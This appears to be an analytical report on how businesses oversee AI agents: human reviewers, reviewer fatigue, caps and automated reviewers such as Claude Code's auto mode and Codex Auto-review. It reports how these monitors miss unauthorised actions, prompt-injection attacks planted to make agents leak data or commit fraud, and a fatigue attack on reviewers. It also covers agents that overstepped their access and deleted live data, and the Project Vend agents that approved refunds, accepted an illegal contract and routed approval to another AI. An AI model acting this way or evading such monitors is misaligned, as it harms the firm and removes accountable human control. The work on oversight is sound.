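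*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops the assumption that the helper is perfect. A junior agent can pass its task to a senior one that succeeds with probability q. At the last step, the junior should escalate if its own chance of success is below q − γ/L, where γ is the cost of escalating. The senior redoes the task instead of checking it, so q isn't quite the same as d, but an unreliable helper makes asking less worthwhile in both cases.

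The rule gives bad results if the firm counts only its own losses in L. An unwanted email to a stranger then costs the firm almost nothing, so the rule would let the agent send thousands. L has to include other people's losses too, such as a supplier's wasted hour, even though the supplier will never bill for it. The rule also relies on averages, which are a poor guide when a single loss could bankrupt the firm. An agent should probably not have the tools to cause such a loss, however small the chance.

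An action that the firm can put right later may still have a high L. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) defines reversibility by what the acting party can restore or compensate for, and warns that people may suffer before the compensation arrives. If an agent mistakenly charges a customer $900, a refund the following week returns the money but doesn't help with the rent payment that failed in the meantime.

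Reviewers also stop good actions, as some of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did. If a refused order holds up the workshop, the firm should add the expected cost of that delay to c.

### Who estimates the chance of an error?

Current evidence suggests that a firm shouldn't rely on the agent's own estimate of p. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict decisions that people had already made, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. Each model then either acted on its prediction or passed the decision to a person. The researchers inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated.

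The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition (66 per cent). On average, they were right in 75 to 80 per cent of cases, but their implied estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76 to 97 per cent. They also differed in how much confidence they needed before acting. GPT-5-mini acted about half the time when it had a 53 per cent chance of being right, while GPT-5-nano acted that often only when its chance was 91 per cent. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted how cautious it was. The test didn't include the largest commercial models, which may estimate their own accuracy better.

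Telling models how bad an error would be helped some more than others. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice in 62.0 per cent of cases without this information, and in 63.9 per cent when told that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating. Adding extended reasoning raised this to 78.8 per cent. Training the model to work through the calculation raised it to almost 100 per cent, as long as the prompt also included the prediction's likely accuracy. Without that figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84 per cent.

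An agent can therefore apply a rule like this one to a value of p that someone gives it, but that value should come from the firm's records. The furniture maker could count separately how often its buyers corrected the agent's reorders and its complaints to suppliers last year. The firm should then raise p for anything unusual, such as a new recipient or a changed bank account.

### 400 actions, four of them harmful

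The probability d depends on how many requests the reviewer gets. Each extra request makes the reviewer a little more likely to miss the next mistake, so a firm can't judge each request separately.

Suppose the agents take 400 actions a day and 4 of them are harmful. A person who reviewed all 400 would notice 5 per cent of the harmful ones, the rate for Anthropic's testers late in their sessions. If the firm instead picked out 20 actions that included 3 of the harmful ones, the reviewer would notice 17 per cent of those, the testers' rate early in their sessions.

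| | Review all 400 | Review a selected 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions the reviewer sees | 4 | 3 |
| Chance of noticing each one | 5% | 17% |
| Harmful actions stopped per day | 0.2 | 0.51 |
| Harmful actions that go ahead per day | 3.8 | 3.49 |

The reviewer stops more than twice as many harmful actions with a twentieth of the questions, but this depends on selecting the actions well. Twenty actions chosen at random would include only 0.2 harmful ones on average, and the reviewer would stop about one a month. To beat reviewing everything, the selection has to contain at least 1.2 of the 4 harmful actions.

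Reid and colleagues suggest letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and having people review those that are high-impact, irreversible, external or new, or about which the system has little confidence. Outsiders who learn a fixed rule can evade it. For example, a fraudster who knows that the firm reviews invoices above $1,000 will send one for $990. Adding a few randomly chosen actions to the twenty makes this riskier for the fraudster and gives the firm some idea of what its selection misses.

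Even when the actions held for review are well chosen, 87 per cent of the harmful ones go ahead. Better information would help the reviewer catch more of them. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers caught about 76 per cent of unsafe requests when the prompt explained an action's consequences. At that rate, the reviewer would stop 2.3 of the 4 harmful actions. But half of the requests in that study were unsafe, which probably kept the volunteers alert.

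Limits on what an agent can do are likely to prevent more harm than either change. If each of the four harmful actions a day costs the firm $1,000 that it can't recover, the daily loss is $4,000, and the selective review saves $510 of this. A cap that reduces the average loss to $100 per action saves $3,600, because it applies to all four actions whether or not anyone notices them. However, some good orders will exceed the cap and have to wait for a person.

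### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the independent researcher Emre Turan simulates this trade-off. He wrote a list of 125 actions that programming agents might take, weighted towards hard cases. He labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen score went ahead, and the others went to a reviewer.

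The reviewer exists only as a formula:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the chance that the reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly, ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. r is 100 per cent for the first C reviews, then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20 per cent. Turan varied the share of actions sent to the reviewer and counted the dangerous ones that got through, either because they weren't sent for review or because the reviewer was too tired to judge them correctly.

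| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the reviewer every action was less safe than sending about two-thirds, at each capacity, because of the reviewer's fatigue. When Turan scored the risk filter by itself and treated every escalated danger as caught, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to send nearly everything. He had set the penalty for letting through an action that should be blocked at 50 times the penalty for a needless question.

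As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the formula. He assumed the shape of the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, so the simulation shows what would happen if people tire in this way. The assumed catch rates are also optimistic, since even the exhausted reviewer catches 20 per cent of dangerous actions, more than Anthropic's testers caught at the start of their sessions. The best share is high because two-thirds of the listed actions were dangerous. A firm where 1 per cent of actions are harmful would probably do best with a far smaller share.

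The simulation also covers an attacker who sends harmless requests until the reviewer is tired and then sends a harmful one. With a capacity of 25 and a filter that sent 88 per cent of routine actions for review, 50 filler requests gave the attacker a 40 per cent chance of success. With a filter that sent only 26 per cent, the attack didn't work until about 100 filler requests, and by 250 it worked as well as against the stricter filter. A purchasing department could face the same attack from someone who sends dozens of trivial order queries before a false invoice.

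Turan also tested whether three reviewers, all language models, would agree on which of the 125 actions were risky. The models played a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded person. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement), but this is little evidence of how far real colleagues would agree. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Real managers may well differ in the same way about a $300 refund, so a firm should settle such cases in writing before it builds a filter.

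### Six ways to involve a person

Besides asking a person to approve each action, a business can change what that person sees, when they see it, or how much damage a mistake can do.

| Option | Where it works well | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a plan | Jobs with many small steps towards one goal | The facts change after the approval, or the plan omits the dangerous step |
| Approve each action | A few large or unusual actions | The reviewer tires, or can't tell what the action will do |
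| Delay a send so that someone can recall it | Emails and orders that aren't urgent | Nobody looks during the delay, and the action goes ahead |
| Cap amounts | Payments, refunds and discounts | Many small actions add up, and a cap on money doesn't limit words |
| Check samples afterwards | Frequent, cheap actions that the firm can correct | The harm has already happened, and rare errors escape the sample |
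| Return the task to a person | Disputes, new situations and large commitments | The person lacks the time, context or practice |

A plan such as "Replace the late hinges by Thursday for under $6,000" gives the buyer more to judge than a request to run one search. But it can't include what the agent learns later, for example that the only seller with stock wants payment in advance. Earlier research cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* found that users preferred confirming steps along the way to confirming only at the end, because an early error can spoil everything after it. It is sensible for the buyer to approve the plan and for the agent to stop for approval again before the step that the firm can't undo.

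Software for approving single actions now offers more choices than yes and no. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject each tool call. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for confirmation or hand control back so that a person can change the details. With an edit option, a buyer who sees an order for 2,000 boxes can change it to 2,000 hinges instead of refusing it and waiting for another attempt. OpenAI took a stricter approach with Operator, an early web-browsing agent. It asked the user before taking actions with real-world consequences and refused some high-risk tasks. On sensitive sites such as email, it required the user to watch while it worked, which saves the user little effort.

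A delayed message goes out unless someone stops it. If the buyer is ill, the complaint to the supplier is sent after a one-hour delay, whereas an approval gate would hold it. Delays therefore suit messages that are usually fine, where the main danger is a mistake that someone will soon notice, such as a complaint about a delivery that arrives ten minutes after the agent wrote it. A delay takes almost none of the buyer's time, so c is low. The delay has to happen before the message leaves the firm's server.

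After that, the remedies are so slow that an agent can place ten more orders before any of them takes effect. Reid and colleagues note that the other organisation's cooperation, contractual dispute processes and the courts all work at human or legal speed.

An agent's work can be hard to undo automatically. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes the standard method from database design, which pairs each step with one that compensates for it. A cancellation can compensate for an order and a refund for a payment, but nothing can compensate for a sent email. The paper's design sorts actions in advance into those the firm can compensate for fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit permission for the last group. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works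 offered any way to roll back. Restarting an agent can make things worse if it repeats its earlier steps instead of undoing them.

Caps on what an agent can do also delegate authority to it, and they work without anyone's attention. They need a total as well as a limit per action, since 400 payments of $200 come to $80,000. The firm can also cap the number of messages an agent sends. A limit of ten emails a day to people who have never written to the firm would have stopped most of AI Village's 300 emails to charities and journalists.

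Checking a sample of actions afterwards is better for measuring errors than for stopping them. If the firm checks one in five of its 400 actions and notices 17 per cent of the harmful ones in that sample, it finds one about every seven working days, after the harm has occurred. But the results show which kinds of action go wrong and help the firm estimate p, which it needs for its other decisions. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, 52.3 per cent of the software practitioners surveyed check an agent's results afterwards, 50.5 per cent restrict the agent beforehand and 30.8 per cent review its work step by step. A quarter reported that their attention was limited or had declined.

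Returning the task to a person is the most expensive option, but it avoids the bias that comes from seeing the agent's answer first. It also keeps people in practice, which is one reason Reid and colleagues recommend reserving a share of decisions for them. The furniture maker's buyers might negotiate one order in ten themselves.

### What ten clean runs prove

Many firms would like to review an agent's work closely at first and relax as it proves reliable. Newlin (2026), in *When to Let Your AI Employee Act Without Review*, proposes specific rules for this on the blog of Viktor, a company that sells such an agent. At first, a person approves every output of each task. After ten runs in a row without a material correction, an internal task moves to spot checks of one output in five. Work that outsiders see needs twenty such runs. A material error sends the task back to full review, and the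 count restarts if the task's data, audience or tools change. Irreversible external actions, such as customer emails and payments, always stay under review.

Ten runs without a mistake are very weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If an agent makes a mistake with probability p in each independent run, the probability of n runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest error rate compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence, which is about 26 per cent for ten runs.

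| Clean runs in a row | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

If the test is ten clean runs in a row, an agent that gets a task wrong one time in ten has a 35 per cent chance of passing with its first ten runs. If it can keep trying, it will pass after about 19 runs on average, without having improved.

The table's figures also hold only if the reviewer catches every error. A run counts as clean if nobody corrects it, so a careless reviewer produces long clean streaks. If the reviewer notices half of the mistakes, ten clean runs are compatible with an error rate of about 52 per cent. At the 17 per cent detection rate of Anthropic's fresh testers, even 300 clean runs are compatible with an error rate of nearly 6 per cent. The firm should test its reviewers with planted errors before relying on a clean streak.

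Newlin's spot checks are slow to catch a bad promotion. Suppose the task is wrong one time in ten and the checker notices half of the errors in the outputs they see. The firm would need 100 runs on average to find one error, and ten mistakes would have gone out by then.

Ten clean runs can still be enough when little is at stake. If a wrong figure in an internal summary costs $5 to correct, the error rate is 26 per cent and the reviewer notices half of the errors, a review costs $1.50 and prevents an average loss of only 65 cents. For the $5,800 hinge order, the firm should stop requiring approval only when p falls below 0.2 per cent, which would take about 1,500 clean runs, or 29 years at one order a week. Newlin reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler rule, under which payments always need approval.

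His list of reasons to restart the count omits a new version of the underlying model, which matters especially for agents. The clean runs show only how the old version behaved.

### What companies do now

*45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work* (Gillespie, 2026) reports a survey conducted for Zapier, which sells automation software, including a tool for human approvals. In July 2026, a research firm surveyed 518 executives at director level or above at US companies with at least 100 employees.

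| Human approval of AI-powered work | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| None, the AI has full autonomy | 15% |
| Only for high-stakes actions | 30% |
| For most actions | 29% |
| For every action that people can feasibly review | 26% |

In the survey, 52 per cent of respondents said their company decides which actions should wait for a person by whether the action can be undone, 49 per cent by its value or business impact, and 66 per cent by what regulation requires. Respondents' own preferences don't follow reversibility very closely. Without being told first, 61 per cent would let an AI post on the company's social media account and 60 per cent would let it approve a budget item under $1,000, although the budget item is usually easier to reverse.

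The survey covered only companies with a written AI policy, so it leaves out firms without one, which may supervise AI less. Its questions also covered AI-powered work in general, which includes much more than agents. Gillespie claims that companies that review every action get no better output than those that review only high-stakes ones, but the published results contain no measure of output. They show that 38 per cent of executives say their company has lost time, money or reputation because of unsupervised AI. Of those executives, 49 per cent think their workplace now has too much oversight of AI, compared with 9 per cent of the rest.

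People who build agents provide better evidence because they describe particular systems, not an executive's impression of a whole company. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on 306 survey responses and 20 detailed interviews, including some about insurance claims, customer care and human resources. According to the summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68 per cent of the agents in use ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74 per cent depended mainly on people to evaluate their work. But some questions received far fewer than 306 responses, and the survey is nearly a year old. The number of steps is also a poor measure of risk, because the furniture maker's agent needed only five to complain to its supplier, cancel the order and spend $5,800 elsewhere.

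## Can another AI system do the approving?

If a human reviewer has time to check only twenty of the agents' 400 daily actions, something else has to decide about the other 380. Fixed rules can handle many of them. A rule can check that an order costs less than $6,000 or that a bank account is on an approved list, but it can't judge whether the instruction "sort out the late hinges" covers cancelling the order. An AI reviewer can make that kind of judgement.

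The agent proposes an action, and the reviewer judges it before the software carries it out. The software carries out routine actions without asking anyone. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job, and after repeated blocks the software asks a person. In Claude Code, Anthropic sets the limit at three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If nobody is available, the software ends the job.

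At the furniture maker, such a reviewer might let the agent reorder screws but block a payment to an unfamiliar bank account. The buyer would hear about the payment only if the agent asked for permission or kept trying.

### From an option to the default

Anthropic introduced its reviewer, auto mode, in March 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026), it was available only on Team plans at first, and an administrator had to approve its use. Anthropic presented it as a middle path between asking about every step and skipping all checks, which some developers already did.

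On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, including Pro, Max and Team. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those three plans the following week. The change would extend automated review beyond Claude Code, but Anthropic notes that the safety data it published in August applies only to Claude Code.

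OpenAI released a similar reviewer for its programming agent, Codex, in April. Codex works within fixed limits on files and network access, and a person previously had to approve any step beyond those limits. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the limits stay the same and only the reviewer changes. OpenAI also sells "workspace agents" for office tasks. ITPro's *Four things you need to know about OpenAI’s new workspace agents* reports that a firm can make these agents ask permission before sending an email or editing a spreadsheet.

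Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub made "assisted permissions" generally available for its Copilot agents on 26 October (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Copilot lets AI approve its own terminal commands*). Companies can make this mode the default or switch it off (Thomas, *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement*). Copilot can also approve changes to code if an administrator allows it (GitHub, 2026, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*).

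In Copilot Studio, the Microsoft product closest to ordinary business, an AI system can decide on staff requests. Microsoft gives the example of a trip that follows the travel policy, fits the budget and is booked well ahead. It suggests leaving complex decisions to people.

| Product | What the AI reviewer decides | What happens to doubtful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | Whether an action may run | The reviewer blocks them, and a person decides after repeated blocks |
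| Codex's Auto-review | Whether the agent may go beyond its fixed limits | The reviewer refuses them, and the software stops the agent after repeated refusals |
| GitHub's assisted permissions | Whether a request is clearly safe | They wait for a person |
| Copilot Studio's AI approvals | Whether a staff request meets the firm's criteria | The firm can send them to a person |

GitHub's version still interrupts someone for every request that isn't clearly safe. Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions interrupt people less but rely more on the reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 720 went beyond the fixed limits and would have needed a person's approval. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those seven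 cases, so only three questions reached a user.

Some products require fewer human approvals without adding another reviewer. According to Techzine's *VS Code 1.124*, Microsoft's code editor now enables Autopilot by default, which lets agents change files and run tools without approval at every step. An advanced version uses a small model to judge whether the agent has finished the job, but an agent can finish the job and still take a harmful step along the way.

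### How often the reviewers are wrong

Anthropic's tests from March measured how often the AI reviewer missed dangerous actions and how often it blocked harmless ones. The reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 unauthorised actions that the company's agents had actually attempted. An employee had refused each of these at the time, or someone had flagged it later. The reviewer also blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions.

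The test found only about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. The sample also leaves out any case in which an agent overstepped but nobody noticed or objected.

If these rates applied to 400 business actions a day, four of them harmful, the reviewer would stop about 3.3 of the harmful ones and hold up one or two good ones. That is far better than the tired employee did in the earlier example, but the rates come from programming, and nobody knows whether they hold for refunds or letters to suppliers.

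Catching more unauthorised actions would mean more interruptions. The reviewer's stricter first stage, tested alone, missed only 6.6 per cent of them but blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions. At 400 actions a day, that would be about 34 needless blocks, and a purchasing department might well switch the reviewer off.

Whether a 17 per cent miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic considered auto mode a large improvement for users who had turned off every check, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully read each request. It called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes systems. By August the company was comparing auto mode with typical users rather than careful ones, citing testers who had missed most of the planted commands.

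OpenAI's reviewer, Auto-review, refused 90.3 per cent of invented cases in which an agent overstepped. It also approved 99.1 per cent of the real requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. Trębacz and colleagues use the second figure to measure convenience. It shouldn't reassure anyone about safety, because if staff approved a dangerous request without reading it, the reviewer would score higher by approving it too. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled Auto-review, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee of security.

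Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Every scenario contained planted instructions meant to make an agent do something harmful, such as leaking data or committing fraud.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Three recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
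| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Anthropic's product did better, but its reviewer had almost no attacks left to stop, because the Claude models resisted nearly all of them on their own. With OpenAI's model, the attack success rate was about two-thirds lower with the reviewer than without it. Some of that difference may come from Codex's fixed limits, which the mode without a reviewer also removes. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review that could score differently.

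Updates to a reviewer can introduce new errors as well as fix old ones. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode for two weeks and gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. A firm that relies on such a reviewer would need to repeat its own tests after each update.

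### 6.3 per cent against 2.4 per cent

The tests so far used planted or collected cases. Anthropic also studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how much harm the agent did and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for it. A harm score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

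Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained harm that was at least that severe and that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. Anthropic found a lower rate with auto mode at every level of severity it tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often serious harm happens in ordinary use. They could differ even if both methods were equally safe. Suppose each method led to 100 seriously harmful sessions, and the safety systems flagged all of them. If the systems flagged 1,600 manual sessions and 4,200 auto-mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent. This could happen if long, unattended sessions more often looked suspicious without being harmful. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode.

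The users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional. Those who turned it on may have been more careful, which would make the reviewer look better than it is, or they may have given their agents longer and riskier jobs, which would make it look worse. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

The grading could favour auto mode too. If the grader and the reviewer are similar models, the grader may also accept an action that the reviewer wrongly accepted, and the harm would go uncounted. Harmful actions that a person approved would not benefit from this similarity. People could regrade some of the sessions to measure this effect, but Anthropic doesn't mention doing this.

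Anthropic published the comparison to justify a change it was already making, and it benefits commercially when customers can leave agents working for hours. In the same announcement, it reported that business customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25 per cent more code changes. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and they agree with the tester study about which method is safer. They are reasonable evidence that auto mode does no worse than users clicking through prompts, but weak evidence that it cuts serious harm by more than half.

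### Seymour Cash

An AI approver did much worse in Project Vend. Anthropic gave the shop a chief-executive agent, Seymour Cash, partly to stop Claudius from handing out discounts and free goods. Seymour announced that it had to approve all financial decisions and that every price had to leave a margin of at least 50 per cent.

Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, and the number of free items halved. Seymour turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to go easy on a customer but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89 per cent of all such requests. The shop also gave three times as many refunds as before and twice as many store credits. Refunds and store credits gave up the whole price rather than part of it, so an owner who tracked only discounts would have thought the new boss was strict.

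Anthropic concluded that the business may have started to make money in spite of Seymour, its AI chief executive. Seymour may not even have caused the fall in discounts, since so much else about the shop changed during the same period. Seymour also didn't object to the illegal onion contract. On some nights, Seymour and the other agent exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

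Seymour's job differed from auto mode's in ways that probably contributed to the outcome. It set sales targets, discussed strategy with Claudius and celebrated good days, so it was a business partner as much as a check. Trębacz and colleagues argue for keeping the roles separate, because an agent trained to finish a task tends to treat an approval step as an obstacle. Their reviewer only has to decide whether an action should go ahead.

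### Two copies of the same mistake

Anthropic says Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. It suspects that training models to be helpful made them behave like a friend who wants to be nice. A second copy of a model can catch a slip, such as ordering 2,000 boxes instead of 2,000 hinges, because it probably won't make the same one. It is less likely to catch a bad decision that comes from a tendency both copies share or from information both lack.

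Suppose a reviewer misses a share m of the mistakes it doesn't have in common with the agent, and all of those it does. If s is the share of mistakes they have in common, the reviewer misses

**s + (1 − s) × m**

If m is 17 per cent and the reviewer would make none of the agent's mistakes itself, it misses 17 per cent of them. If it would make half of them too, it misses 58.5 per cent. For an agent that gets 2 per cent of its orders wrong, the share of all orders that are wrong and still go through rises from 0.34 to 1.17 per cent.

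Nobody has published a value of s for business agents. Auto mode shows that it can't be close to 1 for every kind of mistake, since Anthropic's reviewer is itself a Claude model and still caught most of the 52 unauthorised actions by Claude agents. In one internal case, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing chose a role with full administrative control, and the reviewer caught the mismatch. But people had noticed all 52 actions, so the test can't measure how many mistakes the agent, the reviewer and everybody else miss.

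A reviewing model from another company might share fewer of the agent's mistakes, though models from different companies can still make the same errors. Fixed limits are a more dependable addition. For example, a bank set to refuse payments to unlisted accounts will refuse them even if both models approve the invoice.

### The dispute over keeping people in the loop

Andon Labs doubts that people can do this job for much longer. Its Y Combinator profile calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". In a blog post about its San Francisco shop, the company says its employees there don't depend on an AI's judgement alone "for now", but predicts that people "will not be able to stay in the loop". Andon works instead on AI control, which is research on how to keep AI systems safe even when the models misbehave.

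Mitchell and colleagues largely agree that "oversight degrades the overseer", but they want developers and employers to redesign the work so that people can do it. Among other things, employers would give reviewers breaks, rotate them between tasks, drop targets that reward fast approval, and choose reviewers who gain nothing from approving. Agents would complete a sensible unit of work before submitting it for review. Software would check whatever needs no judgement, so the proposal leaves some room for automated review.

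The evidence fits Andon's view when a busy person is answering a stream of prompts, but it fits less well when decisions are few or unusual. A colleague stopped the onion contract, although only because they happened to know the law, and one of Andon's reviewers blocked an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Hossain and colleagues' experiment also suggests that human review is more than a mirage, because volunteers approved 55 per cent of unsafe requests when they saw a short description but about 24 per cent when the prompt clearly explained the consequences.

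Mitchell and colleagues have less evidence that their full programme would work. Most of their measures come from research on other kinds of automation, and they call for tests on agents. Breaks, rotation and practice also take up some of the time that a firm bought the agent to save. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so a developer who adds these measures could lose customers to one who doesn't.

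Andon's prediction that people will drop out is already partly true in programming. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of an Anthropic blog post, daily changes to Anthropic's shared code grew from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. The team that builds Claude Code now has an AI system sort each change by risk. Low-risk changes need no human approval if they pass the automated checks, medium-risk ones need one person and high-risk ones need two.

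Between June and September, the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled, while the share it later had to undo fell by over 40 per cent. These are the company's own figures. The team also relies on other automated tests, releases new versions in stages and can quickly switch off a faulty feature. The furniture maker could copy the sorting by risk, but not the ability to switch off a fault.

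Under this arrangement, people stop handling routine approvals but still decide the risky ones, an outcome neither side quite predicts. They may also be badly prepared for those decisions. A person who gets three questions in 10,000 actions has more time for each, but has seen little of the agent's ordinary work and may not recognise what is unusual about the question. Yan's participants didn't become stricter when they saw fewer prompts. The skill exercises that Mitchell and colleagues recommend, in which people regularly do the work without AI, would therefore matter more with an automated reviewer.

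Another objection is that better training will eventually make agents safe enough to need no supervision. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that even a very good agent has to serve people whose needs conflict. For example, the workshop manager may want the replacement hinges at any price, while the bookkeeper wants to wait for the cheaper ones.

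### When the reviewer is software

When an employee approves a bad payment, the firm can ask them why. With an automated reviewer, the log records only that software allowed it. The firm still has to answer to outsiders, but internally, the administrator who left the reviewer on, the manager who wrote its criteria and the buyer who gave the agent the job could reasonably blame one another. They could also blame the developer, which may have turned the reviewer on by default while warning that it can fail.

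Cloud Wars quotes Derah Onuorah, a product manager for Microsoft's Copilot Studio: "Humans always stay in control, as they can veto approval decisions." This works if someone reviews the decision before it takes effect. A manager who receives a list of 200 approved trips on Friday can veto all of them, but the veto comes too late for the travellers who left on Wednesday.

In Project Vend, a colleague told the AI agent Claudius that it had no authority to hire a security officer. Claudius replied that the offer would need the chief executive's approval anyway. The chief executive was Seymour, another AI agent, so that approval wouldn't have involved anyone who could be held responsible for the decision.

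A firm can avoid this by making one employee responsible for the reviewer. That person would decide what it may approve, test it with planted errors, read a sample of its decisions and have the power to turn it off. At the furniture maker, this person shouldn't be the buyer, who needs hinges by Thursday and so has a reason to loosen the settings.
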